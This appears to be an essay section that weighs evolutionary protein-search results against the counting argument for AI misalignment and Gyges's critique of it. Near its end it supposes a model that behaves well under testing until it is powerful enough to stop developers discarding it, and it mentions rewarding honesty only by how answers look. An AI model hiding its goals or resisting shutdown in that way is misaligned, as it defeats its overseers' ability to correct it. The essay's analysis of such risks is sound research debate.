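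The game is possible because words tend to have other words as neighbours. There are about 457,000 strings of four letters, and Scrabble dictionaries accept roughly 4,000 of them, fewer than one in 100. WORD has 100 neighbours that differ by one letter, so if words were scattered at random, we would expect about one of these to be a word. At least ten are, including CORD, LORD, WARD, WOOD, WORK and WORM.

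Working proteins cluster even more strongly. The natural form of β-lactamase has 4,997 neighbours that differ by one amino acid, and by Miller's curve about 4,400 of them still work. If working chains were scattered at random at a rate of one in 10⁷⁷, we would expect none of these neighbours to work. Miller accepts that selection can keep evolution on a continuous path of working chains, exploring only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. But he doubts that such paths are common enough to connect very different proteins without a special bias in how working chains are arranged.

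The origin of the first useful chains is also harder to explain. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* (2024) notes that it is fairly easy to see how evolution improved working enzymes, but much harder to see how new functions began. Isakova and colleagues favour the view that early proteins formed from shorter pieces joining together, and that many protein families began independently.

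### When a search takes exponential time

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues studied how the time it takes evolution to find a target grows with the length of a gene. In their model, a gene is a sequence of L letters, each one of DNA's four. The gene works if at most a fraction c of its letters differ from an ideal sequence, and the target is the set of sequences that work. In the simplest case, no sequence outside the target has an advantage over any other, so the gene drifts at random until it reaches the target.

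The expected time grows exponentially with L if c is less than 3/4, and no faster than L² otherwise. A random gene differs from the ideal one at three quarters of its positions on average, so the search is fast only if a typical random gene already works or nearly works. The cube with a limit on average squared error had a similar threshold.

Suppose c is 1/2 and a gene of 1,000 letters is just outside the target, with 501 letters wrong. There are 501 possible changes that improve the gene, one for each wrong letter, and 1,497 that make it worse, three for each right letter. Most searches therefore drift away from the target, even when they start this close. The expected time to reach it is about 10⁶⁵ generations, whereas bacteria have had fewer than 10¹⁴.

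Selection can make the search much faster by rewarding partial progress. Suppose each additional correct letter multiplies an organism's fitness by r, and the population has N members. The supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, shows that the search takes polynomial time if

c × (1 + rᴺ⁻¹/3) ≥ 1.

With an advantage of only 1% per letter (r = 1.01), a population of 100 still needs a target with c of at least 0.53. A population of 1,000 can find one with c as small as 0.00015.

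However, extra correct letters have to help even when the gene is far from the target. If they help only once half the letters are right, the expected time for a gene of 1,000 letters is again about 10⁶⁵, even in an unlimited population, because the gene first has to reach the halfway point by chance.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution solves the problem by repeatedly producing new starting points near the target, for example by copying an existing gene. Running many searches in parallel doesn't help if they start far away, and neither does scattering many targets at random through sequence space. If each copy starts k changes from the target, about Lᵏ⁺¹ copies are enough to make success very likely, even without selection along the way. Pavlogiannis (2014), in *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, puts the chance that a single copy goes straight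 to the target at roughly one in Lᵏ. With 1,000 letters and two changes to make, that is about one in a million, so a billion copies are plenty even though almost all of them fail.

### Why existing proteins occupy so few dimensions

If evolution searches near its starting points, the proteins we see may cover only a small part of the proteins that would work. Isakova and colleagues tested this by measuring the dimension of thousands of protein families in vertebrates and bacteria, where a family consists of versions of the same protein in different species.

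They counted how many pairs of sequences in a family differ at no more than r positions, and measured how fast this number grows as r increases. For points spread along a line, doubling r doubles the number of pairs. For points on a surface, it multiplies the number by four, and for points that fill a solid, by eight. In general, the number of pairs grows in proportion to rᴰ, where D is called the *correlation dimension*.

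They then estimated the volume a family occupies as V = (r_max)ᴰ, where r_max is the largest difference between any two of its members. To compare families, they converted the volume into the number of positions that would produce as many sequences if each could hold any of the 20 amino acids:

effective dimension = log₂₀ V.

For example, if D is 3 and the two most distant members differ at 200 positions, V is 8 million and the effective dimension is 5.3. Eleven positions with five options each allow about 49 million sequences, fewer than the 64 million that six completely free positions allow, so their effective dimension is 5.9.

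A protein with 300 positions that could each hold any of ten amino acids would have an effective dimension of 231. The families Isakova and colleagues measured had far lower dimensions, some close to 1 and only a few above 10. In Gammaproteobacteria, a group of bacteria whose common ancestor lived about 1.5 billion years ago, the effective dimension was between 5 and 8. For most families taken from all bacteria and archaea, it was between 10 and 16.

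To find out why, the researchers simulated protein evolution. In their model, a given share of amino acids is allowed at any moment, and each change to the protein can alter which ones are allowed elsewhere. This let them separately vary the strictness of selection, the amount of epistasis and the shape of the family tree. They made the simulated sequences about as different from one another as those in real families.

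The simulated families had similarly low dimensions. Stricter selection could explain why one family had a dimension of 1 and another 2, but not why the dimension was 2 instead of 200. Epistasis lowered the dimension only slightly. The shape of the family tree mattered more. The dimension rose when every sequence descended separately from the ancestor, but it stayed far below the maximum. It reached the maximum only when the researchers drew working sequences at random, with no common ancestor. They concluded that descent from a single starting sequence is by far the largest cause of the low dimensions.

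Related proteins have a low dimension because they still share many of the amino acids they inherited. Proteins have had about one substitution per position since the last common ancestor of all life. If substitutions fall at random, that leaves about 37% of positions untouched. In the simulations, a family needed about nine substitutions per position to approach the maximum dimension, which would leave only 0.01% untouched.

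Isakova and colleagues estimate that Gammaproteobacteria have explored on average only 10⁻⁶⁴ of the sequences that might work. For DnaA, a protein that starts DNA copying, there could be 10³⁶ working sequences for every known one. They regard these figures as upper limits. Their model assumes that the share of allowed amino acids is the same throughout sequence space, but a chain close to a natural protein is much more likely to work than one close to a random chain. Miller assumes nearly the opposite, that practically nothing works far from the natural protein. Neither has measurements from most of that region.

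### A low dimension can come from the starting point

Someone who looked only at existing proteins might greatly overestimate how many constraints a working chain has to satisfy. Suppose that half of the amino acids work at each of 300 positions, whatever the other positions contain. Hitting the target then takes 300 bits, one for each position. If an observer measured an effective dimension of 5 and assumed that the other 295 dimensions had to be exactly right, they would calculate 1,275 bits.

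Data on values could mislead in the same way. People share their ancestry and much of their culture, and the fine-tuned models whose bad behaviours changed together came from eight original models. The participation ratios in both cases may be low partly because the people or models have moved so little from a common starting point.

How this affects the small-target argument depends on what the data are supposed to represent. If living people are examples of acceptable goals, they may leave out many other acceptable goals because they share a common origin, and the target could be larger than human variation suggests. If existing models are examples of the goals an AI system could have, their common origin may mean that many ways to go wrong are missing from the data. Critics who relied on the low participation ratio would then be underestimating the number of independent constraints.

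Low variation among existing models still helps predict systems that developers build from them in similar ways. It helps less the more a new system differs from its predecessors, just as protein families reach higher dimensions after more substitutions. Isakova and colleagues identified the effect of the starting point by simulating evolution with and without a common ancestor. A similar test for AI would compare models fine-tuned from one original with models trained separately on different data.

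### Whether the AI argument repeats the creationist error

Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the case for AI catastrophe contains the same mistake as the creationists' argument. Both start from a huge number of possibilities, nearly all of them bad, and treat the outcome as a random draw from them. Evolution keeps partial successes, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96% alike, so turning one into the other is much easier than making either from nothing.

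Gyges argues that AI development has the same advantages. Its training targets come largely from human data and human concerns, and each new system resembles earlier ones that researchers can study. Developers are "searching from where we are", so they only need to understand the next system well enough to build it safely, just as engineers can assess a bridge without considering every possible arrangement of steel and concrete.

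Gyges disputes the claim that disaster is nearly inevitable, but does not claim that AI is inherently safe. Some training targets, such as pure mathematics, contain little about human values, and developers could cause a disaster by misjudging how large a step they have taken or how well they understand what they already have.

Gyges cites several passages from Yudkowsky as evidence that proponents rely on counting. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that there are two to the trillionth power possible minds with descriptions of up to a trillion bits, so any claim about all minds has that many chances to be false. In 2013, he wrote that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. In their 2025 book, he and Soares wrote that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, no matter how people train it.

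These passages make different claims. The 2008 passage supports the orthogonality thesis, that minds with almost any goal are possible, and Gyges acknowledges that it could be read this way. The 2013 passage is probably true, but it only describes what would follow from choosing goals at random. The book's claim covers any kind of training, so it needs evidence about training. The comparison with creationism refutes the inference that training will miss the good goals because there are so many bad ones, but it doesn't refute separate reasons to think training misses, such as the difficulty of rewarding honesty when raters can judge only whether an answer looks honest.

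The book claims that humans would not be an AI's favourite things out of everything it could create. Gyges treats this claim as a counting argument too. But extremal Goodhart gives it a basis that doesn't involve random draws, because the number of options also matters when a system searches them for the one it rates highest.

### Any useful protein or one acceptable goal

Evolution did not have to produce β-lactamase, because any chain that helped an organism survive would have counted as a success. The estimates for binding ATP and for β-lactamase show how much that matters. Gyges describes fitness as a moving target, since it means whatever tends to spread at the time. Developers, by contrast, need a goal that people would accept, and a system with some other goal is a failure even if it does something impressive. This difference favours the small-target argument, because evolution's success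 at finding something useful is weak evidence that a search will find a particular thing.

Protein engineers are a closer comparison because they also decide in advance what they want. Miller advises them to start from a protein with a similar structure that already does the job weakly or does a similar job. Isakova and colleagues report that researchers have designed some working new enzymes, but that large proteins with complex functions and little resemblance to known ones remain difficult to design. Engineers can therefore hit a specified target, but much more easily when something close to it already exists.

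### Survival and ratings

Natural selection acts on what a protein does. If a bacterium's β-lactamase fails to break down an antibiotic, the bacterium may die, even if the enzyme looks well made. Developers, by contrast, have to judge an AI system's goals from its behaviour, and the raters who score that behaviour make mistakes.

Even rare mistakes can ruin a search that keeps partial successes. Suppose someone checks each wheel of Dawkins's lock after every try and always recognises a right letter, but accepts 1% of the wrong ones. A random letter is right one time in 26, so an accepted letter is right only 80% of the time. The search ends sooner than it would without these mistakes, but all 23 letters are right in only 0.6% of cases.

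Evolution avoids this problem partly because a harmful change that spreads by luck still faces selection in every later generation. Developers can also keep testing an AI system, as long as the tests can detect the error and people can still correct the system.

Protein designers also have trouble with imperfect tests. Isakova and colleagues note that experiments on designed proteins often check whether cells can make the protein, whether it dissolves and whether it folds, but not whether it does its biological job. Passing the easier tests can be weak evidence that a protein does its job. Tretyachenko and colleagues took 45 chains from a random collection, without selecting any for a function, and put them into bacteria. The bacteria produced 35 of them, 24 of which dissolved at least partly.

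### Where the search starts

The best support for Gyges's comparison is that developers begin with a model that has already learned from a great deal of human writing. A small update to that model can produce a large change in behaviour. If an acceptable goal is only a few changes away, the time needed to find it depends little on the total number of possible goals.

But in Chatterjee and colleagues' model, a search that starts near a target can still drift away. To reach the target, it needs either feedback that pulls it closer or many fresh starts. In AI training, feedback can't correct errors about values that the training data never test.

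Predictions are also more reliable close to what is already known. According to Isakova and colleagues, AI models that learn from natural proteins can accurately predict whether a protein works if it is several mutations away from a known one, but they do badly when there are many mutations, even if they specialise in a single function. Gyges's case relies on developers taking small steps from systems they understand. A system that gained far more power than its predecessors might face choices unlike any in its training, and its learned idea of what people value could be as unreliable there as the models' predictions about heavily mutated proteins.

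Starting over is only possible when failures do little harm. A gene can produce a billion faulty copies without endangering life on Earth, and the one copy that works can still spread. Developers can likewise discard a model that behaves badly in a test. But a model might behave well until it has enough power to stop them from discarding it, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.
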